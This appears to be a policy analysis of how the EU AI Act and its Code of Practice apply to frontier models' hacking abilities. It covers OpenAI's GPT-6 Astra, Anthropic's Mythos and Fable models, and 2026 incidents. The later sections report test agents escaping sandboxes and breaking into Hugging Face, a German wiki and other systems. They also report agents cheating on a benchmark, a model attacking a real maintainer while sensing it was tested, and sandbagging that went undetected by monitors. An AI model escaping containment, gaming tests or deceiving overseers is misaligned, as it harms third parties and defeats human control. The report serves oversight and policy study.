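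Zero Energy is closer to the second condition for Critical, which is a complete attack on a hardened target given a general goal. It also suggests that the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra is a real step in ability, not just in benchmark scores. A signatory could use such a network to make its tiers measurable, for example by placing a model in Tier 3 once it succeeds in at least 10 of 20 runs.

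The GPT-6 Astra tests also have a weakness that does not show in the scores. When OpenAI told the model to do badly on purpose, it could do so undetected by its monitors. Such sandbagging matters less for a model already classified at the top level, because hidden ability could not raise its level further, but it would matter a great deal if a similar model scored just below Tier 3.

### What the system card leaves out

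OpenAI treats the system card and the Model Report as separate documents, so a gap in the card does not prove that the report has the same gap. Comparing the card's section on cyber capabilities with the Code's list still gives some idea of how much the public learns:

| What the Model Report must contain | What the system card has |
|---|---|
| Test results and scoring methods | Extensive, with known faults in the tests |
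| How the company brought out the model's abilities | Partly, including tools, time and number of agents for the supervised tests |
| Human baselines, if there are any | None |
| At least five random samples from each relevant test | None |
| Estimates of the probability and severity of harm | None |
| Reports by external evaluators | A summary; Irregular published its own account |

The card would probably satisfy much of what the Code requires on test results. OpenAI describes what each model was given, how it scored success, and why some scores may mislead. It also reports that it changed the grading of one public benchmark after finding errors.

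The card is much weaker on risk. It reports that Astra can break into a browser in a day or two, but not how many more attacks OpenAI expects, how much damage they might do, or how far the safeguards reduce either figure. The published benchmark results also reflect the access that approved defenders get through Daybreak Blue, not ordinary customers' access. The Model Report's comparison of the model with and without safeguards is probably the most useful unpublished information on cyber offence.

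OpenAI withholds the technical details and the names of the products that Astra broke into because some systems may still be unpatched. That reason is sound for a public document, but it would not justify redacting the Model Report.

Failures are worth publishing too, as the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview shows. *Section 3*, an online summary of the model's cyber results, reports that it completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a practice network of industrial equipment and found no new exploits in a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. Those two limits are more useful to a hospital's security staff than another high score, because they suggest that in spring 2026 installing updates promptly still offered real protection, at least against this model working alone. Astra's results in September make that much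 less certain.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, dated 17 November 2026, again has a section on tests for the Critical level. Outsiders can follow the trend across models if OpenAI keeps the same tests. But it has already retired several because they had become too easy for its models, and each replacement makes the models harder to compare.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that the company meets the requirements of the EU Code and of laws such as California's through separate public documents, including a "Frontier Compliance Framework".

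In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had formal thresholds for biological weapons and for automated AI research but not for hacking. Under the policy, Anthropic would investigate a model's ability to carry out cyber operations, but it set no safeguards in advance. The Code requires tiers for cyber offence, so Anthropic needed more than its voluntary policy to comply. Even without a formal threshold, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026 because of the model's hacking ability.

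The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap, and adds regular risk reports with rules for outside review. GovAI analysed the first version with this structure and concluded that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments "that won't be followed in practice". It also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

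The Code limits that danger for signatories. Anthropic can rewrite its voluntary policy at any time, but it must still give the AI Office measurable tiers, a forecast and a justified decision about each model. A company that has not signed has made no such commitment.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework had a single cyber level, which a model reached if it gave attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. This covers both kinds of uplift more naturally than OpenAI's tiers do, because the help could go to beginners or experts. But the level is defined by harm, while the Code requires tiers defined by what the model can do. Google DeepMind also used "alert thresholds", test scores set below the level, to get an early warning. Scores like these could supply the measurable part of a tier if the company explained how they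 relate to the harm.

### METR's example framework

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) follows the Code's structure more closely than any of these documents. METR wrote this sample Framework for the Code's third draft and updated it on 13 August 2025 for the final text. It is not any company's policy. METR left gaps for companies to fill in and gave up its copyright so that anyone could reuse it.

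The August version has one cyber tier, which a model reaches if it can carry out damaging attacks by itself at a cost similar to or lower than that of human experts. METR's test for this is whether the model can solve, with 50 per cent reliability, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours.

METR revised the document on 18 November 2025. Apart from adding California's law and marking which passages come from which law, the main change for cyber offence was a second tier:

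| | Tier 1 (August and November) | Tier 2 (November only) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Damaging attacks without human help | Sophisticated campaigns lasting several days |
| Test, at 50% reliability | Challenges that take an expert 8 hours | Challenges that take an expert 40 hours |
| Protection of the model against theft | RAND's level SL3 | RAND's level SL4 |
| Access | Identity checks for advanced hacking functions | Highly vetted users only, with background checks and limits on use |
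| Contact with authorities | Possible referral of criminals to the police | Advance notice of expected abilities to government cybersecurity agencies |

The tests are much easier to apply than OpenAI's descriptions. An evaluator needs a set of challenges, reliable estimates of how long experts take, and enough runs to establish the success rate. Outsiders could also use the published numbers to check a company's decision.

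But METR's description of the first tier depends on cost, while the test for it covers only success and difficulty. Suppose a model solves eight-hour challenges half the time but uses €50,000 of computing for each. It would reach the tier, although a human expert would do the work for a small fraction of that. The test errs on the safe side, and computing costs tend to fall, so leaving cost out is probably better.

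Both tiers cover models that attack by themselves. A model that doubles an expert's output, or guides a beginner through each step, could increase the risk without solving long challenges alone. METR acknowledges this gap and suggests that companies add tiers based on uplift. In November it also noted that companies may need separate tiers for helping beginners and helping experts, which would roughly match the Code's two kinds of uplift.

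At least one model, the later version of Claude Mythos Preview, passed the first tier within months, judging by its results on AISI's 20-hour range "The Last Ones". At the rate of progress AISI measured in February 2026, models would go from 8-hour to 40-hour challenges in about eleven months. Astra may already have reached the second tier, since an attack on a hardened browser would probably take a skilled researcher more than a working week. However, OpenAI has not published how long the attack would take a human.

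A company that adopted METR's second tier could therefore face a difficult decision soon. It would need SL4 security before it started to develop such a model, but the Code's chairs said this level of security did not yet exist in March 2025. Taken literally, the rule would stop development until it did. The example also depends heavily on forecasts, for which METR includes a section, because the company has to predict a model's hacking ability before training begins.

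Companies should not treat METR's example framework as a safe template. In August, METR warned that the example might not fully comply with the Code. In the November revision, METR said it does not believe the example is state-of-the-art or "reduces risks to acceptable levels". The Code requires a state-of-the-art Framework, so by METR's account, a signatory that copied the example without improving it would fall short.

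### What outside reviewers can check

Among outside reviewers, GovAI read Anthropic's voluntary policy and judged how its commitments had changed, while Irregular and AISI tested models on hacking tasks. None of this work so far has been an audit of whether a signatory complies with the Code. Such an audit would require the signatory's confidential Framework and Model Report.

A reviewer can still learn quite a lot by comparing a public summary with the Code, clause by clause. OpenAI's summary has no fourth tier and no forecast, and its rule on updates is looser than the Code's. Each difference is a reason for the AI Office to look at the confidential version, but none proves a breach.

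Independent testing is better at showing whether a company has placed its model in the right tier than whether its safeguards are adequate. AISI's Zero Energy results support OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical, and would have counted against a lower rating. But they came three months after the release. AISI also tested the model with its safeguards switched off, so the results cannot show whether the safeguards that OpenAI relied on to justify the release were good enough.

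To judge that, a reviewer would have to attack the model as customers receive it and report how often the safeguards fail. OpenAI's 91.5 per cent refusal rate covers only one layer, the model's own refusals, against jailbreaks that OpenAI selected. The filters and monitoring behind it should stop some of the remaining requests. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes this arrangement as "defense in depth", with containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. An outside test of all the layers together would be much more informative than separate scores for each, because a criminal has to get past them all.

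## A model held back for its hacking ability: Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model at the time, and decided not to release it to the public. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the main reason was the model's skill at hacking. The company's voluntary scaling policy, which had no threshold for hacking, did not require the restriction.

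Anthropic instead gave selected organisations access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to USD 100 million in free use, after which participants would pay.

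### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, its previous best model. The first two results below come from *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), and the third comes from the system card.

| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 2, in several hundred attempts | 181 |
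| Complete control of a fully patched program, in tests on about 1,000 open-source projects | none | 10 |
| Reproducing known flaws from a description (CyberGym) | 67% | 83% |

The Firefox result has important limits. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws in a newer version, and the test left out the browser's sandbox, so a success was not a complete break-in. Almost every successful run also relied on the same two flaws. When the testers removed those two, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models. In all, it exploited four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 exploited only one, and did so unreliably.

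Carlini and colleagues also had the model look for unknown flaws in real software. It found thousands that they considered serious, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. The OpenBSD search took a thousand runs and cost less than USD 20,000. Human reviewers checked 198 of the model's reports and gave 89 per cent of them the same severity rating as the model had.

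Outsiders could not check most of these findings in April, because software makers had fixed fewer than 1 per cent of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret. Anthropic published digital fingerprints of some reports so it could later prove what it had known.

### Epoch AI's review

Some sceptics suspected that the model's hacking ability had been exaggerated. The research organisation Epoch AI examined the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, published on 11 June 2026, and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills.

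For exploitation, it combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared the model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. Some people had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they had looked at results from an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one partners received.

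The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But spending on finding flaws had also jumped, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier AI tools. The start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased.

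Neither example rules out a gain. Curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs, so there was little left to find, and recognising a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one in a large program. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged better which flaws mattered.

The independent evidence is therefore strongest for the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that this ability was Anthropic's main concern.

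### Which kind of uplift

The Code describes two kinds of uplift, lower barriers to attack and greater impact, and the evidence here is stronger for greater impact. A group that already knows how to attack could use far more flaws with a model that reliably writes exploits. An exploit is only one stage of an attack, but AISI had also seen the model take over a whole practice network that had no active defenders.

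The evidence for lower barriers is mostly an anecdote. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to run code on another machine, and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. They do not report how many engineers tried and failed, and engineers at an AI company are far from typical beginners. An uplift study would have been much more convincing.

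Epoch AI's distinction also matters for a signatory's tests. If older models could already find most of the flaws, the uplift from Mythos Preview came mainly from exploit generation, and a signatory that tested only vulnerability discovery could have missed most of the added risk.

### The release of Claude Fable 5

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations. By then, the first partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for a model of this class.

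Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released only to trusted partners, but it has much stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests and answers for signs of hacking. When they block a request, it goes to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still gain little.

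More than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, according to early company data quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That suggests modest inconvenience for ordinary users, but it does not show how often a determined attacker would succeed.

Researchers at Amazon soon found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. TNW's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* describes the order as the first export control aimed at specific AI models.

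Anthropic then tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones could find the same flaws, and every model tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If those results are right, the bypass gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also blocks harmless programming work more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

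Anthropic still offers both general and restricted access. In September it made Fable 5.1 generally available and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). In October it opened a wider verification programme for security professionals, with three levels of access.

### Was Mythos Preview on the EU market?

A signatory must give the AI Office a Model Report when it places a model on the EU market. The Act defines placing on the market as the first supply of the model for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The definition has no minimum number of customers and no exception for selected partners. If even one Glasswing participant used Mythos Preview in the EU through Anthropic's programming interface, the model was probably on the EU market, and the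 free credits would make no difference.

It is not publicly known whether anyone did so. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* describes the named partners as US companies, and Anthropic did not name the other 40 or so. But several of the named companies have large European offices, and an engineer who used the model at work in Dublin or Munich would arguably be using it on the EU market.

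Laura Caroli, who was involved in drafting the Act, disagreed, telling POLITICO that the EU had been sidelined because the model was not on the market. The law firm CMS, in *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, thinks Anthropic could probably rely on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development before release. That argument looks weak for Glasswing, because the partners were securing software they supply to customers and the terms already included a price for later use.

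Anthropic's own use of the model might also bring it under the Act. Staff had worked with an early version since 24 February. The European Commission's guidance counts internal use that is essential or that affects the rights of people in the EU. It would be hard to prove that the use was essential, since Anthropic had sold its services without Mythos Preview. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

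If Anthropic placed the model on the market on 7 April, the Model Report was due that day, or by 28 April with the extension for companies acting in good faith. These reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic sent one. It had outside groups test the model for all four of the Code's specified risks, which suggests that it at least had the Code in mind.

The European Commission describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", so the AI Office may have had no right to be told about the model if it was not on the market.

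The position became clearer with Fable 5, which Anthropic offers worldwide. Under the Commission's guidelines, everything a provider develops from one large training run counts as the same model. So Mythos 5 arguably came under the EU rules once Fable 5 was on sale in Europe, even if nobody there could use Mythos 5. An assessment that covered only the version with strong safeguards would then be incomplete.

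### Staged access and the decision to restrict

Measure 5.1 of the Code gives staged access as an example of a safety mitigation. As the law firm Gilbert + Tobin paraphrases it, a provider can start with registered users and widen access after successful monitoring. Anthropic did much the same, widening access from about 50 organisations to about 200 and then to the public, with stronger safeguards at the last step.

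Anthropic monitored three kinds of requests from the first partners: those that are almost never harmless, such as building a worm; those with some legitimate uses but a high potential for harm, such as writing exploits; and everyday security work, such as looking for flaws. It blocked none of them, because defenders needed these functions.

The arrangement therefore depended on keeping other people out, but a handful of people in a private online forum gained access on the day of the announcement and used the model regularly afterwards, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). Each of them had a version in which classifiers did not block requests. A signatory that relies on vetted access has to include such leaks in its risk estimate.

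Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) summarises Measure 4.2 as a rule on "go/no-go decisions", but the measure also allows providers to restrict a model, as Anthropic did. Anthropic publicly attributed the restriction to the jump in the model's abilities and did not mention a tier, though its confidential Framework may contain one. The restriction fits Measure 4.2 well, but it is unknown whether the procedure behind it did.

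### What EU bodies could see

In April, POLITICO asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about the model. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had not been able to test the model, according to The Decoder. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, declined to comment. The AI Office was in regular dialogue with Anthropic under the Code, but POLITICO got no answer on whether that dialogue included Mythos Preview. Britain's AISI had already tested the model.

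Some of the sharpest criticism came from people who had written the Code. Yoshua Bengio found it deeply concerning that companies, not regulators, were deciding how to handle such risks. Marietje Schaake called for disclosure rules and oversight. Daniel Privitera said that Europe had no plan for securing access to the most advanced models.

Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives to discuss the model's cyber risks, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice (IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). OpenAI, meanwhile, was offering the Commission access to a new model. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

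Before then, the Commission could only request access, and its officials planned a trip to San Francisco at the end of May to do so (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Within days, Anthropic agreed to let ENISA join Project Glasswing, which would make ENISA the first EU body with access (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)).

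The EU could not take up the offer immediately because it first had to set up a secure way to connect, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides were also negotiating how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems while European bodies used the model (heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*). Then the newer models went offline under the US order. In late June, Anthropic restored Mythos 5, first for a group of US organisations.

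ENISA eventually got access to Mythos 5, a Commission spokesperson confirmed in MLex's *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*. It is now testing it and GPT-6 Astra. TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA has, so outsiders cannot tell whether the tests cover the model's safeguards. It is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem, since the AI Office, not ENISA, enforces the rules for models.

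### Did the rules work, or was Europe lucky?

GGI, an international alliance of law and accounting firms, takes the favourable view that the voluntary Code shaped Anthropic's conduct before anybody could enforce it. Anthropic had signed the Code, and it used the measures that the guidance on systemic risk suggests: vetted users, staged access, monitoring, and no publication of the model's weights.

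The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) draws the opposite lesson. ENISA had spent weeks asking a private American company for a place in Project Glasswing, and the US government then showed that it could cut off access overnight. CEPS wrote that the EU was "not shaping the ecosystem but queuing for it". It wants the AI Office to be able to test models' hacking abilities itself, without relying on what developers report.

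The second reading fits the events of April to July better. Anthropic took the steps the Code recommends, but there is no public evidence that it did so because of the Code, and its stated reasons would have applied without the Code. Another company could have released the same model in April, and the European Commission could not have fined it or demanded access to the model until August. The Commission had also promised not to treat signatories as having broken their commitments if they were slow to implement the Code in its first year.

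Perfect compliance with the code would not have solved the access problem either. The AI Office learns about the risk from a Model Report, but the report does not let a European hospital or software maker use the model to find its own security flaws. Only Anthropic could provide that access, and it chose the participants.

The Commission's new powers give it more leverage over models on the EU market, but they help much less if a company keeps a dangerous model out of Europe. Somebody elsewhere could still use the model to attack European networks, and CMS considers it unclear whether the Act would then apply to a model its provider had blocked in the EU. Stricter geographic limits on a model may also weaken the AI Office's claim to information about it.

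## Agents that attacked real systems in 2026, and the Commission's response

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents under test had reached the internet and broken into other organisations' computers. Nobody had told the agents to attack those targets, and no criminals were involved. It is unclear whether the Code's definition of cyber offence covers such cases. The incidents gave the Commission an early reason to use the enforcement powers it gained on 2 August.

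### The intrusion at Hugging Face

The best-documented case began while OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The models had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use, and the test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents got around that restriction, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' systems for the benchmark's answers. From 11 July they ran their own code on servers belonging to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated one of the attacks and copied some private test data into a public dataset.

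The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also obtained credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. OpenAI (2026) found that they had also entered four accounts on four other services. Inside OpenAI's own network, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator rights over part of the cloud infrastructure. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

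Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own and disclosed it publicly on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. Hugging Face also replaced the affected credentials and informed law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The next day, OpenAI linked the activity to Hugging Face and notified the company, and on 21 July it disclosed its own role. It then restricted access to the research model, delayed some training and tightened security in its test environments.

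OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. OpenAI admits the managers who later handled a related outage did not know about the message board.

OpenAI traces the behaviour mainly to cheating. Its models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Training had also sometimes rewarded agents for similar tricks.

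The Code's elicitation rules require roughly this kind of test, in which the model does not refuse to hack. Assessing cyber offence can therefore cause real cyber-attacks if the test environment fails, and a more capable model makes this more likely.

### Other incidents

Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three more intrusions. A Claude model had reached the internet while working in or with an outside company's test environment, and had then entered the real systems of three organisations without authorisation. Anthropic discovered the intrusions while reviewing records of old tests. Chan's *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026) reports that two of the organisations had not noticed anything. Without Anthropic's review, they might never have known.

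A similar incident occurred in July, when the British government's AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published in October, AISI reported that no harm resulted.

AISI then replayed the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent, although the model often described such an attack as harmful when asked separately. Newer Claude models attacked less but said more often that they were being tested, so part of the improvement may disappear outside tests. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

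OpenAI's agents had also taken over a German wiki in May. They were allowed to read the site but not write on it, yet thousands of them got past the restrictions and posted about 18,000 messages, apparently to collect tips for their tasks, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) mentions another case, in which OpenAI paused an unreleased model after it left its test environment and posted on the software platform GitHub.

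Meta has said that its models also hacked real systems during pre-release tests, and The Brussels Times lists Alibaba among the companies with similar incidents. One company's carelessness is unlikely to explain all of these incidents, because several developers with different models and test environments had the same kind of failure within a few months.

### Cyber offence or loss of control?

The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* calls the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic "loss-of-control incidents". The label fits the Hugging Face case well because the Code's definition of loss of control includes a failure to direct a model reliably. The agents ignored limits on internet access and communication, and OpenAI did not stop them during the eight days between the first intrusion and its alert, although it could still shut them down once it understood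 what was happening.

Whether the case also meets the definition of cyber offence depends mostly on scale. The attack was sophisticated, since the agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them. But it involved only 41 servers at one company and a limited amount of stolen data, so it is hard to call it large-scale.

The case still belongs in a cyber offence assessment, because the Code requires signatories to assess risks, and a small attack can be good evidence of the risk of a large one. An attacker with the same access to Hugging Face who wanted to do damage might have tampered with models and datasets that thousands of companies download. OpenAI itself concluded that its models' skills work against real systems, and any estimate of what a criminal could do with those models should take that into account.

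The AISI case is also relevant to both risks. The model kept attacking after AISI told it the target was real, which is a problem of control. Planting malicious code in a shared software project is an efficient way to attack many victims, because everyone who installs the software receives the code.

The German wiki incident is mainly an example of loss of control. The agents defeated the site's restrictions, but they used their access to post messages on a dormant website. Anthropic's three intrusions are harder to classify, because an unnoticed break-in could mean either that the model was skilful or that the defences were poor. Better test design might have prevented an attack if the model misidentified a real system as part of the exercise, but if it had identified the system as real, the problem is more fundamental than test design.

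### Serious incident or near miss

The Code has no separate deadline for loss of control, so a signatory has to look at the harm. A tentative classification would be:

| Incident | Main risk under the Code | Serious incident? | First report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Loss of control and cyber offence | Yes, a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| OpenAI's own network | Loss of control | Yes, a serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
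| Anthropic's three intrusions | Loss of control, possibly cyber offence | Probably | 5 days |
| German wiki | Loss of control | Doubtful, given the modest harm | 5 days, if serious |
| AISI's test | Loss of control and cyber offence | No, a near miss | None |

OpenAI discovered the breach of its own network on 19 July and its models' role at Hugging Face on 20 July. The first reports were therefore due by 24 and 25 July respectively. Euractiv reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act, in an article linked from its later piece *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

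The deadline for OpenAI's own network could be earlier. The company opened an internal security incident on 5 July, after agents caused an outage, and another of its teams had seen agents break the rules in May. The Code does not specify whose knowledge within a company starts the deadline, but a company should not get more time because its teams did not talk to each other.

Anthropic disclosed its three incidents on 30 July, so it knew about them by then. Any report on a serious breach was therefore due by 4 August, or earlier if the review had found the intrusions before 30 July.

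Whether the report was on time is least clear for the wiki incident. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed in September that OpenAI had filed a report but would not give the date. The report was months late if OpenAI recognised the problem in May and filed in September, but it may have been on time if OpenAI identified the agents only at the end of August. Regnier also warned that such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned measures.

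The five-day deadline applies only to signatories. Meta and Alibaba have not signed the Code, so they may have had no duty to report comparable break-ins.

### Does the research exemption cover these tests?

According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act applies to providers "placing on the market general-purpose AI models in the Union". Two paragraphs of Article 2 then limit its reach over research:

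- **Article 2(6)** excludes models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- **Article 2(8)** excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on models before they go on the market. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that Article 2(8) probably puts the incident outside the Act's reporting rules. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that other lawyers have made the same point about the Commission's inquiries.

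This argument is strongest for OpenAI's research model, which did most of the damage and which the company never released or planned to release on the market. The exemption also has a practical reason. The Act is meant to make providers test their models thoroughly before release, and a company that could be fined for what happens in a test might test less or use easier tests.

Digital SME, an association of small technology companies, starts from the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had been released in Europe. Its provider therefore had duties to secure it and report serious incidents. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before a model goes on the market, so it is hard to see how it could exempt tests of a model already on sale. Switching off refusals for the test probably does not make GPT-5.6 Sol a different model under the Commission's guidelines.

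By the same reasoning, the exemption would not cover AISI's test of Mythos 5, because its sister version, Fable 5, was already on sale. But AISI is a British public body, and Anthropic could reasonably object to being held responsible for AISI's decision to leave the internet connection on.

The exception for real-world testing does not help the Commission, even though the agents attacked real servers. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned trial with real users or surroundings. A laboratory experiment does not become such a trial because the agent escapes.

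People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg of a third argument, that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research (summarised in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Article 55(1)(b) supports this argument because its duty includes risks from development, most clearly for models that later reach the market.

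Astra could be such a case. On 19 July, a second internal model from the same family as Astra used material that other agents had left behind to create an administrator credential in OpenAI's systems. The Commission could ask whether OpenAI took this into account when it assessed Astra before the September release, without having to regulate the test itself.

The exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6) adds little to OpenAI's defence, because a company that builds research models to improve its products would struggle to show that the models' "sole purpose" was science.

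Article 2(8) therefore probably protects OpenAI for the research model, but not for GPT-5.6 Sol or for what the company did afterwards. Even exempt research must still comply with the rest of EU law, and a victim can go to the police, as Hugging Face did.

The timing of the incidents could be as much of an obstacle for the Commission as the exemption. They all happened before 2 August 2026, when its power to fine providers began to apply, and EU law does not normally allow retroactive penalties. A fine would be easier to defend if it concerned conduct that continued after that date, such as failing to update a risk assessment or complete an incident report.

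### The Commission's powers since August

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). The €15 million limit applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

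European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). Several of its rules are useful for assessing cyber offence:

- **Depth of access.** The Commission can ask for the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that runs it, including every level of access the provider's own staff have.
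- **Speed.** It can set minimum requirements for the model's performance. A slow connection could otherwise make a long hacking test impossible to finish.
- **Secrecy.** It can make the provider switch off logging of the Commission's tests, so the provider cannot learn the tasks and train later models on them.
- **Urgent measures.** If there is a risk of serious damage and an apparent breach of the Act, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings.

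With staff-level access, the Commission could test a model with and without its safeguards to measure their effect. Public tests of GPT-6 Astra have not established how much its safeguards contribute.

In the Hugging Face case, the useful measure would have been an order to stop the test or isolate it better, but the research exemption makes the legal basis for such an order uncertain. Keeping a model off the market would not have helped, because the model that did most of the damage was not going to be marketed anyway.

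The Commission collects information before it opens formal proceedings. If it reaches preliminary findings against a provider, the provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing. The Commission can fine a provider up to five years after the conduct, or after the conduct ends if it is continuing. It can also make a provider's promises legally binding and close the case. For OpenAI and Anthropic, binding promises about how they isolate their tests would probably do more good than a fine, since both have already admitted the failures.

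### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission moved from general questions to specific ones over about four months.

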